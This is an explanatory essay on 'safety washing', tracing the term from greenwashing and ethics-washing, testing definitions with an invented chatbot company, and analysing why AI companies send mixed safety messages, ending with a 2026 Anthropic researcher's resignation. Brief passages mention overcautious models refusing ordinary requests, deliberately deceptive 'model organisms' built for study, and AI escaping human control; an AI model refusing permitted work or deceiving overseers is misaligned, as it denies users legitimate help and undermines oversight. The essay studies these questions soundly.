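# Safety washing: how AI companies' safety statements are shaped, and how to judge them

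## What is safety washing?

Safety washing means misleading people into thinking that an AI product is safer than it is, or that its maker cares more about safety than it does. Some writers spell it "safetywashing". The term is modeled on "greenwashing", which means making a company or product look better for the environment than it is.

Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish a good deal about safety, including policies, test results and promises to governments. Outsiders mostly have to take this on trust, since few can rerun the tests or attend the meetings where a company decides whether to release a model. As a result, a company can appear more careful than it is, and critics can apply the term "safety washing" to anything they dislike. The term therefore needs a fairly strict definition to be useful.

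### Greenwashing and its offspring

The biologist Jay Westerveld coined the term "greenwashing" in 1986. According to *From Greenwashing to Machinewashing* (Seele and Schultz, 2022), he was criticizing hotels that asked guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the planet without mentioning that this saved the hotels money on laundry.

*Safetywashing* (Scholl, 2022), the essay that popularized the term among people who work on AI risk, also discusses the towel signs. Scholl guesses that the signs do the environment a little good on balance, and that some of the hoteliers who put them up sincerely care. But hotels would probably care less about wasted water if water cost less.

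Scholl's other example is a two-acre butterfly preserve that the oil company Chevron owns in southern California. Scholl writes that Chevron spends little on the preserve and many millions on television advertisements about it. Scholl notes that this claim seems to come from one book hostile to Chevron. The numbers looked plausible to Scholl, who confirmed only that the preserve and the advertisements exist.

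Both examples can mislead people without a false statement. Guests who reuse towels do save water, and the butterflies are real, but people draw the wrong conclusion about the hotel's motives, or about how much Chevron does for nature overall.

Critics of the technology industry applied the idea to ethics in 2018. *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (Wagner, 2018) described policy makers who agreed that something must be done about technology but could not say what, and settled on ethics as the soft alternative to law. Wagner credits the term "ethics-washing" to a talk that Chris Marsden gave in Cambridge that May. One of Wagner's examples is a conference panel where a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team kept stressing how ethically the company behaved. The panellist blamed the British government for the health data of 1.6 million people being shared without a legal basis.

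Wagner also proposed six minimum criteria for taking an ethics programme seriously:

- It involves the people it affects early and regularly.
- Someone independent oversees it.
- Outsiders can see why it reached its decisions.
- It keeps to a stable list of standards and can justify the choice.
- It does not stand in for fundamental rights.
- It spells out what happens when its commitments conflict with the law.

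Most of these would carry over to a safety programme with hardly a change of wording.

By 2021 the complaint had a sizeable literature. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (Green, 2021) reviewed it and treated ethics-washing as talking about ethics, without any commitment to act, in order to deflect criticism and hold off regulation. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger gave a first-hand account of serving on the European Commission's expert group on AI, where only four of the 52 members were ethicists. His job was to draft "red lines" that AI applications should never cross, and he says industry representatives who wanted a more positive document got them removed. This is one disappointed participant's account and should be weighed accordingly.

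Green's other main case is Google, which employed Timnit Gebru and Meg Mitchell to lead a team on ethical AI. Google tried to make them and their co-authors retract a paper on the harms of large language models, saying the paper ignored recent technical advances that reduced those harms. It later fired both Gebru and Mitchell.

*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, distinguishes a "reputational asset" from a "binding constraint". The distinction is useful because a binding constraint will eventually stop a company from doing something it wanted to do.

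The term "machinewashing" appeared at around the same time. In *Beware corporate 'machinewashing' of AI*, Obradovich, Powers and colleagues compared the technology industry with the polluters of the late 1960s and early 1970s, who answered their critics with huge advertising campaigns. Their modern examples were Google's seven AI principles, a Microsoft book on "human-centered" AI, and an ethics panel at the software company SAP. They complained that some of these campaigns gave an illusion of change "without the verifiable reality". Seele and Schultz later defined machinewashing as a strategy of misleading behaviour about ethical AI, which can include lobbying against stricter rules. (They credit Wagner with coining the word, though it does not occur in Wagner's chapter.) "AI washing" has a different meaning. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (Elsayed, 2026) defines it as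 overstating how much AI a product uses or what that AI can do.

### The word reaches AI safety

Wagner and Green worried mostly about companies fending off regulators. Scholl focused more narrowly on the field of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. The field was attracting more money and attention every year. In a July 2022 essay on LessWrong, a forum popular with alignment researchers, Scholl argued that the more the field grew, the stronger the incentive became for people to present themselves or their projects as more helpful to alignment than they were.

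The one example was a new company that planned to train AI models to operate every software interface in the world, which it called the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl tried to reconstruct the company's reasoning, which seemed to be that the work would gather feedback on what people want, and that people often wish AI could do more in the physical world. Scholl guessed that the project did more harm than good, but acknowledged having read only the company's website and spoken to nobody there. The example therefore illustrates a suspicion of safety washing rather than an established case.

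Scholl proposed the name, arguing that people can more easily notice, and so avoid, something that has one. The term may already have been in use, though Scholl had searched Google and LessWrong beforehand and found little. A commenter with the username jacquesthibs recalled hearing "safety-washing" a lot while working on AI ethics in 2018, and thought most of those conversations had happened on Twitter and perhaps Slack. If the commenter remembered correctly, the word is about as old as "ethics-washing" and people in two neighbouring communities came up with it separately, which is plausible because the pun is obvious.

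In January 2023 came Vaintrob (2023), in *Beware safety-washing*, on the Effective Altruism Forum. Lizka Vaintrob had drafted the post before noticing Scholl's. It gives the definition that opens this section, more or less, and then a list of things a company might do:

- choose whichever approach to safety is convenient and concentrate on that
- say "safety" while meaning other qualities the public wants, such as a chatbot free of bias and hate
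- set up a safety team and show it off to journalists and safety-minded visitors, but give it little power
- spread the idea that worries about AI safety are crazy

Unlike the others, the last of these lowers people's estimate of the danger without changing the company's reputation for care. The public can still come to believe a product is safer than it is.

Vaintrob conceded that some of these things might be better than doing nothing, but worried that people would take jobs at a company, or fund it, because they misunderstood what it does, and that others would relax when they should be preparing. A company with a reputation for safety would also have less reason to pay for actual safety work. Scholl made a similar point in the comments under the earlier essay, arguing that people talk themselves into building more powerful AI because the organisation's leaders "pay lip service" to safety.

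The term has since spread and is now used more loosely. AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) applied it to the international summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, from the viewpoint of conventional safety engineering. *Safetywashing*, a later benchmark study, uses the term for the narrower problem of safety scores that rise simply because models become more capable.

### The parts of the concept

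Accusing a company of safety washing involves four claims: the company said or visibly did something, an audience took it in, the audience came to believe something as a result, and that belief is more optimistic than the facts warrant.

A company can make a safety statement without using words. Seele and Schultz sort misleading behaviour into words, images, omissions, symbolic acts and lobbying, and add a category for AI systems that mislead, such as software that imitates a human. A safety team with no power and an ethics board whose advice management can ignore are both symbolic acts in this sense.

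The same statement can mislead one audience and not another. Jimrandomh, another commenter under Scholl's essay, could not imagine a smart person who was paying attention falling for the software-interface company's argument. Jimrandomh thought such claims instead got in the way of political pressure and eased the consciences of the researchers involved. A company's own staff are an easily forgotten audience, but they may be the people who most need to believe its claims.

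AI safety washing differs from classic greenwashing in its audience. *Defining Greenwashing* (Spaniol, Danilova-Jensen et al., 2024) distilled 79 scholarly definitions into six requirements. One is that the firm is marketing a product or service, which it takes to mean marketing to consumers, so claims to recruits, investors or governments don't count. A definition of safety washing with that restriction would exclude much of what worried Scholl and Vaintrob.

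The belief may be that the product is safe, or that the company cares more about safety than about other goals, such as shipping first. A company can mislead people about one but not the other, since a careless company may happen to make a harmless product, and a company that cares a great deal about safety may still sell a dangerous one.

### The documents

Much of the argument concerns three kinds of text. A safety framework sets out a company's rules for testing its most capable models and what it will do if they prove dangerous. It usually names capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must add safeguards or stop, such as being able to give substantial help with making a biological weapon. A system card is a report, released with a particular model, that describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards. A voluntary commitment is a public promise,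 to a government or to everyone, that the company was not legally required to make.

Broadly, a company uses its framework to state in advance what it will do and its system card to report what it found and did for a given model, so a reader can compare the two. The weakness is that the same company writes both. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to these policies, argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that companies are grading themselves against inadequate standards that they also wrote.

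Companies also change their safety promises. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, July 2026) reported on the latest grades from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+. Weakening a promise is not by itself safety washing, though, and it takes some care to say when it becomes so.

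### Lies, omissions, dropped promises and honest mistakes

Take an invented company, Pellam, which sells a chatbot. Its customers worry that the chatbot could help someone make a weapon.

- A lie: Pellam announces that an outside laboratory tested the new model before release. No laboratory did.
- A true but selective statement: Pellam's system card reports that the model refused 99% of dangerous requests in English. Pellam's staff also tried the requests in other languages, where the model refused only 70%, and the card leaves this out.
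- A sincere promise, later dropped: Pellam's framework says that the company will halt training if a model crosses a certain threshold. The executives mean it. Eighteen months later a rival pulls ahead, and they replace the halt with a softer rule.
- An honest failure: Pellam tests the model thoroughly, publishes every result along with what the tests could not cover, and releases it. Three months later a user finds a way around the safeguards that nobody had thought of.

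Which of these count depends on whether washing has to be deliberate.

| Case | If washing requires intent | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | Yes | Yes |
| Selective statement | Only if Pellam left out the figures in order to mislead | Yes |
| Dropped promise | Not when Pellam made it; yes if Pellam knowingly lets people go on relying on it | Yes, from the change of rule until the audience learns of it |
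| Honest failure | No | No, provided Pellam claimed no more than its evidence supported |

Scholars of greenwashing have argued for years over whether it requires intent to deceive. Spaniol and colleagues include intent among their six requirements, but concede that it is often difficult to establish because many companies overcommit and fall short to varying degrees. In Darden School of Business' *Greenwashing in the Eye of the Beholder*, the strategy professor Michael Lenox likewise calls intent central and "very hard to prove". Lyon and Montgomery (2015), in *The Means and End of Greenwash*, define greenwash as communication that misleads people into overly positive beliefs about an organisation's environmental practices or products, whether or not anyone intended to mislead them.

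For someone outside the company, the definition that doesn't require intent is more useful. A reader who obtains Pellam's missing figures can show that the system card gave a false impression, but showing why the figures are missing takes internal emails or an employee willing to talk. Deliberate deception may also be the less common case. Trellis, an outlet that covers sustainable business, quotes a British study of green advertising that attributed most greenwash to "ignorance and/or sloppiness". That finding is old and comes from another industry, so it is weak evidence about AI companies, though they probably make some careless statements too.

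Dropping intent makes it harder to exclude the honest failure. Pellam did give its customers too rosy a view of the chatbot, so Lyon and Montgomery's wording, taken literally, might cover this case, though hardly anyone would want it to. The natural fix is to judge a claim by what the company knew, or would have known with reasonable care, when it made the claim. Accountancy Europe's *Types of greenwashing* (2026) does something similar by placing greenwashing on a scale from negligence through recklessness to fraud. The sloppy omission falls on that scale, but the honest failure does not, because it wasn't even negligent.

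The dropped promise is the hardest of the four. Environmental critics have dealt with similar cases. The Erb Institute's *Are companies’ ESG and net zero commitments a form of greenwashing?* describes how the argument over greenwashing has spread from particular products to net zero pledges, which are promises about the future. If Pellam announces its change of rule plainly, nobody is under a false impression any more, though critics can still call the new rule reckless or the company faithless. If Pellam quietly edits the document while its salespeople keep talking about the halt, it is safety washing on either definition.

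A third possibility is that the original framework let the executives rewrite it whenever they liked, but Pellam talked about it as though it were fixed. Then the public had the wrong idea from the first day, even though everyone at Pellam was sincere. So it makes sense to read a framework's amendment clause along with its promises.

### If nobody agrees on what safety requires

One commenter on *Beware safety-washing* argued that it is very hard to say objectively that a company is doing AI safety wrong, because nobody knows the correct approach. By contrast, we can look at a company's carbon emissions or at how a farm treats its animals. The commenter feared that the term "safety washing" would become a "bludgeon" against anyone with a different view of the best approach.

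A researcher who finds the arguments for human extinction from AI flimsy, and therefore works on nearer dangers such as faulty medical diagnosis or misaligned weapons, could easily be accused of safety washing despite sincerely working to make AI safer. The commenter had a personal stake in this because they held roughly these views.

Vaintrob accepted the point about bludgeons but doubted the contrast, because people do not know the correct approach to humane food or the climate all that well either. Spaniol and colleagues describe a Danish case that supports this. A court held that the slogan "Danish pork is more climate-friendly than you think" was not misleading, while accepting that consumers find it difficult to judge the environmental impact of pork. Measuring that impact would not have settled what shoppers took the slogan to mean.

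There is still a real difference. Seele and Schultz point out that everyone can see an oil spill, but the harms of AI are abstract, the systems are opaque even to experts, and a software update can change the product after the company has made its claim.

How much the objection weakens the concept of safety washing depends on what the company claimed. The objection does apply to a claim like "Our model is safe." If competent people disagree about whether a model is safe, an accuser cannot prove that the claim is false. The accuser can sometimes show that the company presented a disputed judgement as settled, which is a less serious charge but a fair one.

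People can check claims about conduct, such as whether Pellam ran the test or whether its safety team can block a release, without a theory of AI safety. They only need access, and getting it is a practical problem. People can only partly check a claim like "Safety is our first priority" because it is vague, but what the company did when safety was expensive is evidence about it.

Researchers can work on nearer dangers without misleading anyone, as long as they say which kind of safety they mean. The word becomes misleading when a company uses it to mean only that its chatbot is polite, while its audience will hear a promise about catastrophe. Companies and critics now use "safety" so broadly that this can happen without anyone planning it.

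Critics of ethics washing faced a version of the bludgeon problem too. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, Bietti (2020) warned that condemning ethics washing can lead to dismissing ethics altogether. Spaniol and colleagues see a similar danger in loose accusations of greenwashing. If people hear the charge often enough, they may assume that every company does it, doubt true claims along with false ones, and stop caring about well-founded accusations.

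## Why do AI companies send mixed safety messages?

An AI company depends on investors, customers, staff and governments, who want to hear different things about danger. A six-month safety delay may look like a loss to an investor and like evidence of care to a legislator, so a company that talks to both will be tempted to describe the delay differently to each.

Some of the better evidence on these pressures comes from Wang, Datta and Dickerson's *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (2024). Between July and September 2023, they interviewed 16 practitioners from 13 companies about what had made their employers take responsible AI more seriously. "Responsible AI" here mostly meant fairness and bias, and the interviewees worked in finance, entertainment, electronics and other industries that use AI. So the findings apply to companies like OpenAI and Anthropic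 mainly by analogy.

### Eight audiences

The table is a simplification. People rarely offer something in return for a particular statement so explicitly, and much of the table is inference from what each group stands to gain or lose.

| Audience | Wants to hear | Can give or withhold | Statements this rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | Growth will continue | Capital | Safety helps sales and won't delay products |
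| Business customers | The product is reliable and won't embarrass them | Contracts | Reliability figures, promises about data |
| Consumers | The product won't hurt them or their children | Subscriptions, public anger | Simple reassurance |
| Staff and recruits | Their work does good, or prevents something worse | Scarce skills, leaks | A mission, frank talk about danger |
| Regulators and legislators | The company will cooperate | Laws, fines, market access | Voluntary commitments, offers of help |
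| The military | The system will work and the supplier won't back out | Large contracts, political support | Dependability, few restrictions |
| Rival companies | Whether anyone else will slow down | Matching restraint, or a faster launch | Promises that depend on what others do |
| Safety researchers | Evidence, including bad news | Credibility, criticism | Detailed results, admitted uncertainty |

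Investors like safety when it prevents lawsuits or wins customers, but dislike it when it stops a launch. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' interests against its stated public purpose of developing AI responsibly. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, published in June 2026 just after the company filed to go public, suggested that this obligation could lead some investors to discount the stock. Investor pressure also varies over time. One of Wang's interviewees, at a small hiring company, said that a startup has more room for principles when it isn't trying to raise money.

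According to Axios, Anthropic led its rivals in June 2026 mainly because of its business customers, though some companies were already looking for cheaper models. Business customers care about the risks they would face themselves. An interviewee at a bank told Wang and colleagues that people trust a bank less once it has damaged its brand. A bank will therefore pay for a chatbot that doesn't leak account details, but has little reason to pay extra for research on whether a future model might escape human control. It may even see a cautious model as faulty if the model keeps refusing ordinary requests.

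A newspaper story about a single consumer can do a company a lot of damage, even though that consumer has little power alone. All 16 interviewees named fear of bad publicity as a major motive, and several kept lists of other companies' public failures to show to reluctant colleagues. Good publicity hardly seemed to matter. Fear of bad publicity gives companies more reason to prevent visible embarrassments, such as a chatbot insulting someone, than to reduce dangers that nobody has seen yet. It can also make them say too little. An interviewee at a social media company said the company worked on responsible AI but was too scared of criticism to mention this in public.

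Unlike most audiences, many staff want to hear about danger. A researcher who thinks that AI could kill everyone is unlikely to join a company whose executives dismiss the idea. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) expected that a good reputation for safety would help a company hire the best people as well as attract customers. An executive recruiting a worried researcher might reasonably say that the next few models could be catastrophic, but would hesitate to say so to a bank.

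Regulators can penalize companies in ways customers can't. Nearly all of Wang's interviewees mentioned legal compliance, and one spoke of fines in the billions. Some said companies go beyond the law to show that stricter rules are unnecessary, much as Wagner suspected from the outside. One interviewee also pointed out that even a weak lawsuit can force a company to hand over embarrassing documents. This risk gives companies a reason to behave well, but also a reason to avoid putting doubts in writing.

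Legislators have concerns besides safety. According to Axios, Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a public fund that would receive half the shares of the big AI companies, and Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed an excise tax on data centres. A company facing proposals like these has reason to talk about its benefits to the public as well as its safeguards.

The military presumably wants a supplier that won't withdraw a system mid-operation because its executives object on ethical grounds. But restrictions that worry a general may reassure the company's own researchers. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was still unresolved in June 2026, and Axios said it had arguably drawn attention back to the company's public benefit status. So shareholders can also see a message meant for the military or the staff, and may draw their own conclusions from it.

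A company's promise to pause if everyone else does is partly addressed to its rivals, who watch for signs that others will slow down. Companies can also be compared with their rivals. Seven of the 16 interviewees said that publicity about other companies mistreating or getting rid of their responsible-AI teams had encouraged their own employers to set themselves apart.

Safety researchers outside a company have little money to offer it, but they can lend it credibility because journalists and officials ask them whether a safety claim means anything. They tend to reward details a sales team would leave out, such as failed tests. An interviewee complained to Wang and colleagues that companies compete to look responsible while nobody can tell them they have done too little, "because no one agrees on what's enough". Researchers are probably best placed to change that.

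### How competition raises the price of caution

Suppose Pellam, the invented chatbot company, has a new model that will bring in $520 million in its first year on sale. Its safety team wants eight more weeks of testing. If Pellam has no serious rival, its customers will wait, and it will get the same money eight weeks later. At an interest rate of 10% a year, the delay costs about $8 million.

Now suppose a rival is about to launch an equally good product, and a fifth of Pellam's customers sign one-year contracts with the rival instead of waiting. Pellam loses $104 million in sales, plus about $6 million because the remaining sales come late. The same eight weeks of testing are now nearly 14 times as expensive, while a speech about the importance of testing costs no more than before.

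If the rival also waited eight weeks, the price would fall back to about $8 million. So even a selfish company has a reason to favour rules that bind everyone, though it might also favour them because small competitors can't afford to comply.

The interviews fit this picture reasonably well. Ten of the 16 participants said that responsible AI came second to a useful product and financial success. One of them said that generative AI had made more people see the problem but had added even more momentum to the business side. Another described how a responsible-AI team survives under such conditions: "We try not to be a gate. We try to be a steering wheel." A team that works this way may never stop a product, even if it improves many.

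Competition sometimes encourages safety work. One interviewee said a company could compete with larger, richer rivals more easily on responsibility than on generative AI itself. This gives smaller companies a reason to advertise how careful they are. Some will have to do real work to support that claim, though others may find that advertising is enough.

Incentives may also affect which safety problems a company works on. Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They considered how much each kind of research would help a company's reputation, satisfy regulators or make its products more useful.

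The largest group of papers, 39%, was about better ways to train models on human feedback. Such training began as a safety technique, but it also makes a chatbot more helpful and less likely to insult a customer. Another 24% were attempts to explain what happens inside a model. Only one paper was about "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately make deceptive to study them, and none was specifically about the safety of many AI systems interacting. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to continue to have weak incentives to work on these two areas and on "safety by design", which aims to build systems that are safe from the outset, for instance with formal proofs.

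A count of papers misses unpublished work, and this one stops in mid-2024, so it is a poor guide to what the companies study now. But it does show how a company could truthfully boast of its safety research while doing mostly the kind that helps sales. That research may still be valuable, since training on human feedback, for example, reduces some harmful answers.

### Policies that daily work can ignore

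Incentives explain why a company would want to please everyone, but not how thousands of people can work for years at a company whose practice doesn't match its policies. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan offered an explanation for this in 1977.

Meyer and Rowan (1977) observed in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations adopt many policies and departments because respectable organisations are expected to. This brings legitimacy and resources, whether or not the policies work. But general rules often suit particular jobs badly, and rules from different sources conflict. Enforcing all of them would merely expose the conflicts. So managers keep the official structure, let people work out the practical details informally, and avoid checking whether the practice matches the structure. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling.

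They expected most of it where outsiders find the results hard to judge. It is much harder to tell whether a school has educated someone than whether a car works. They wrote that hospitals undertake to treat patients rather than cure them, and try to ignore information about cure rates.

Some of an AI company's work is easier for outsiders to judge than the rest. Customers can see within a day whether a model writes good software, but they may never learn whether it would have helped a terrorist. The theory therefore suggests that a company will check more closely whether its capability teams deliver than whether its safety rules change anything. It also predicts that organisations in the same industry will have similar official structures but quite different practices. If so, the fact that several companies have similar safety frameworks is weak evidence that they are similarly careful.

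None of this requires fraud. People in a decoupled organisation assume that their colleagues are doing their jobs, and Meyer and Rowan thought the resulting confidence was "in no way fraudulent". It can encourage people to make things work behind the scenes, but it also makes inspection unwelcome, because an inspection implies that somebody may not be acting in good faith. So a company that resists outside testing may have nothing in particular to hide, although outsiders can hardly be expected to assume so.

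### Talk, decisions and products

In *Organizing for Inconsistencies*, Brunsson (1986) argued that inconsistency can be useful to an organisation whose supporters make incompatible demands. The organisation can satisfy some demands with what it says, others with what it decides and others with what it produces.

The best example is a Swedish town that Brunsson called Runtown. Voters wanted many new buildings, and the town could afford one. Before an election, leading politicians drew up a list of 44 investments with a school at the top, and campaigned on building it as soon as possible. A few weeks after the election, the same politicians ranked the school next to last. A month later they passed a budget that left out the school and the project below it but included four others from the list. Within a year, supporters of many projects had received a speech or a vote in their favor, but the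 town built only one of the four projects in the budget, a new town hall.

An AI company could respond to conflicting demands with a chief executive's speech about caution, a board's vote for a strict safety framework and a product team's early release. This is now known as organised hypocrisy, after Brunsson's *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989). Brunsson meant the term mostly as a description of how organisations survive such demands, rather than as an accusation.

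Organisations can keep conflicting demands apart in several ways. An organisation may argue in one period and act in the next, or allow open conflict on some issues and insist on unity on others. It may also present itself differently to different outsiders, or have one department make statements and another do the work. Some Runtown politicians voted for a measure in the town's executive, where they wanted to get things done, and against it in the public council, where they wanted to show their disagreement.

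Unlike town councils, companies have to build complicated products, which takes agreement. Brunsson therefore expected them to look for markets where everyone wants roughly the same thing. But he also thought companies become more like political bodies as they come to depend on the state. If he is right, AI companies' messages should become more mixed as they depend more on governments, even if nobody at the companies becomes less honest.

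A more worrying implication is that talk can make the opposite action easier. Brunsson noted that after 44 years of socialist rule, a liberal government carried out the most extensive nationalisation of Swedish industry. Perhaps a company famous for warning about dangerous models can likewise release one with less protest than a company that never mentions danger. This is speculation, and one Swedish government is weak evidence for it.

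### Useful vagueness

A company can also give every audience the same statement and let each interpret it in its own way. In 1984 the communication scholar Eric Eisenberg challenged the usual advice that organisations should communicate clearly. People at work often have conflicting goals, and he argued that they can sometimes serve these better by being deliberately ambiguous, which he called "strategic ambiguity".

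Pellam's safety researchers may read "We release our models responsibly" as a promise to delay when necessary, while its sales staff see nothing in it that would stop a launch. Both groups can support the sentence, which Eisenberg called "unified diversity". Pellam can also change its rules next year without contradicting itself. The sentence also preserves Pellam's existing reputation, because people who trust the company will read it generously, while others will ignore it.

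Such vagueness can have purposes other than deception. *Strategic ambiguity in communicating public sector change*, a case study of a New Zealand science-funding agency, argues that ambiguity can help an organisation manage competing demands and encourage outsiders to respond creatively. Jarzabkowski, Sillince and Shaw (2010) contrast this favourable view with research that treats ambiguity as a lasting obstacle to acting together, because people with different, unstated aims find it hard to agree.

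A vague mission statement does little harm to AI safety if the rules beneath it are precise. But people rely on capability thresholds to know when to stop, and if each department can interpret a threshold differently, a department that wants to launch will probably find an interpretation that allows it.

### One release, four true accounts

A company can also send mixed messages without a deliberate strategy, because its departments each make their own statements. Brunsson observed that an organisation can be inconsistent even when each of its members is consistent.

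Suppose Pellam's testers get dangerous laboratory advice from its new model in 3 of 40 trials. Engineers spend three weeks adding a filter, and the testers then get no such advice in another 40 trials. The head of safety asks for two more months to look for ways around the filter. The release committee refuses because a rival is about to launch. Pellam releases the model one week before the end of the quarter it had promised to investors.

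Four teams describe what happened:

- Research, in the system card: "The model gave dangerous advice in 3 of 40 trials before we added a filter, and in none of 40 afterwards. Other ways around the filter may exist."
- Sales, to a bank: "We held this model back until it passed our safety tests."
- Policy, to a committee of legislators: "We delayed a release because of a danger that we found ourselves. No law made us do it."
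- Investor relations, to shareholders: "We launched on schedule, and safety work has not changed our revenue forecast."

Every sentence is true. The legislators will probably conclude that Pellam gives up money for safety, and the shareholders will probably conclude that safety costs nothing. Both conclusions are based on the same three weeks, which cost Pellam little because the schedule had slack. The bank may take "passed" to mean that the problem is gone, but a model that gives no dangerous answers in 40 trials could still give them up to about 7% of the time, at the usual 95% confidence level.

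Nobody mentions the head of safety's request, though it is probably what an outsider would most like to know about. The reasons are ordinary. The researchers consider it a management matter, the sales team never heard about it, the policy team thinks the committee's discussions are confidential, and investor relations sees no effect on revenue.

It is hard to accuse any of the four teams of safety washing if the term requires intent. If it doesn't, Pellam probably did it by misleading the legislators. An executive who read all four statements together and didn't correct them would be harder to excuse than the people who wrote them.

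*A Theory of Leadership Meta-Talk and the Talking-Doing Gap* (Fischer and Alvesson, 2025) similarly argues that managers' talk about the higher purpose of their work is selective and only loosely connected with what they do, and that it need not be either truthful or deceptive.

Staff may also just disagree. If Pellam's head of safety tells a journalist that the testing was too short, and the chief executive replies that it was adequate, the mixed message reflects a real dispute. Pellam could make everyone repeat the chief executive's line, but that would hide the dispute from outsiders, so consistency by itself isn't a good measure of honesty.

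### Can talk change what a company does?

Some critics of AI companies think that none of this matters much, because money decides the outcome. Training the most advanced models costs so much that only giant technology companies and very large investors can pay for it. These funders expect a return, and can take their money and computers to a competitor if a company seems too ready to give up profit. In these critics' view, a company that stays at the frontier has to act to maximise profit, whatever its founders believe, and will keep its safety framework and unusual legal structure only until they become expensive.

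The usual example is OpenAI, whose board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him, and he was back in charge within days. This showed that the board had less power than its legal position suggested. But most of the staff had also threatened to leave, so the episode is evidence of employees' power as well as investors' power.

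The argument is plausible as a prediction about very expensive promises. It applies less to cheaper ones, and it is consistent with a good deal of safety work, since unreliable products lose customers and a disaster could ruin the company. It is also hard to test, because if a safety rule survives, a believer can always say that it hasn't cost the company enough yet. Delaney and colleagues were more cautious. They noted that a wish to reduce large-scale AI risks was an important motive in founding all three companies they studied, but they left values out of their analysis because they couldn't tell how these would affect research priorities.

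More hopeful researchers think that promises can improve a company even when it doesn't yet live up to them. *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013), an article about corporate social responsibility, argued that gaps between words and action can stimulate improvement. In *Timely Hypocrisy?* (2020), Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen criticised Brunsson for assuming that talk mostly replaces action. They argued that it may do so in the short run, but that over several years people can use a company's words against it. They cite research on the oil company Shell, whose talk of sustainable development drew it into discussions with critics and eventually led it to change some of its practices.

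Employees can also use a company's public statements to push it to act on them. The researcher Lisa Koep interviewed corporate responsibility staff in Britain, Ireland and the United States, and one executive called public statements a "commitment device", according to Emerald Publishing's *Tweet this*. People who write such statements for work may overrate them, but Wang and colleagues heard similar things from AI practitioners. One said that a public ethics award had motivated the organisation to deserve it. Another found it easier to raise responsible AI after the company added "user-centricity" to its official values.

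Many such promises also fail. Christensen and colleagues point out that Hershey, Mars, Nestlé and other chocolate makers all declared their support for ending child slavery, while child labour went on supplying cheap cocoa from West Africa. *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020) warns that if managers keep repeating ideals that contradict what the company does, employees first pay attention and then disengage. Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2021), in *Talk-action Dynamics*, accept that a speaker cannot control what follows from a promise, because that depends on whether others take it up and what they do with it.

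The two views are therefore closer than they seem. When aspirational talk works, it is because somebody applies pressure, and according to the profit-maximiser argument, investors usually apply the most. Pellam's staff could probably use a public promise to win three weeks for a filter, but it is much less certain that they could win two months while a rival was launching.

The hopeful view has another problem, which its supporters partly acknowledge. Christensen and colleagues observe that companies tend to describe their ambitions as if they had already achieved them. A company that says "By next June, an outside laboratory will test every model we release" is stating an aspiration and giving critics a date to check. If it instead says "Outside laboratories test our models" a year before any of them do, it might inspire its staff just as much, but it would mislead everyone else in the meantime.

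## Do companies tell different audiences different things?

Pellam is fictional, but real companies also describe the same dangers separately to investors, legislators and the public, and anyone can compare the documents. This works best with documents from the same few months, because a company that said one thing in 2023 and another in 2026 may just have learned something in between.

Two statements contradict each other if they cannot both be true. If both can be true, but someone who had read only one would be surprised by the other, they differ in emphasis. A company may also have changed its mind, in which case the later statement replaces the earlier one, ideally with an explanation.

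Anthropic offers the fullest comparison. Within eleven weeks in autumn 2026, one of its researchers resigned in protest, its chief executive called for slower progress, and the company sold shares to the public.

### A researcher resigns

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who worked at Anthropic on pretraining (the first stage of building a language model), announced on X that he was leaving. He wrote that AI labs were "gambling with our lives", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). He left over recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human help. He had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, as Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, and he criticised both.

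He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe that "it could kill us all by the ...". He added that this was not a marketing stunt.

According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about what would come next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". His account does little to support the claim that Anthropic was already safety washing, but it is more useful as evidence of whether the company's staff believe its public warnings.

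He also gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving after four months, when the company was about to go public. Staff must stay six months before their shares vest. He still held shares in OpenAI, but these would presumably lose value if governments acted on his warning. A financial motive is therefore hard to find, though he could be sincere and still be wrong about the danger.

Some colleagues who stayed agreed with much of this. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic safety researcher, put the chance that AI could kill humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). Anthropic's alignment lead admitted that the company has no clear way to align such powerful systems with human values, according to OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026),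 though that is a machine-written summary of news reports.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive, was less direct on television. The AI-risk campaigner Nate Soares describes an interview that month in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. In Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject to Coxon, insisting that Coxon's concerns were not mainly about Anthropic. Coxon disavowed this almost immediately. The closest Amodei came to answering was to say that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high".

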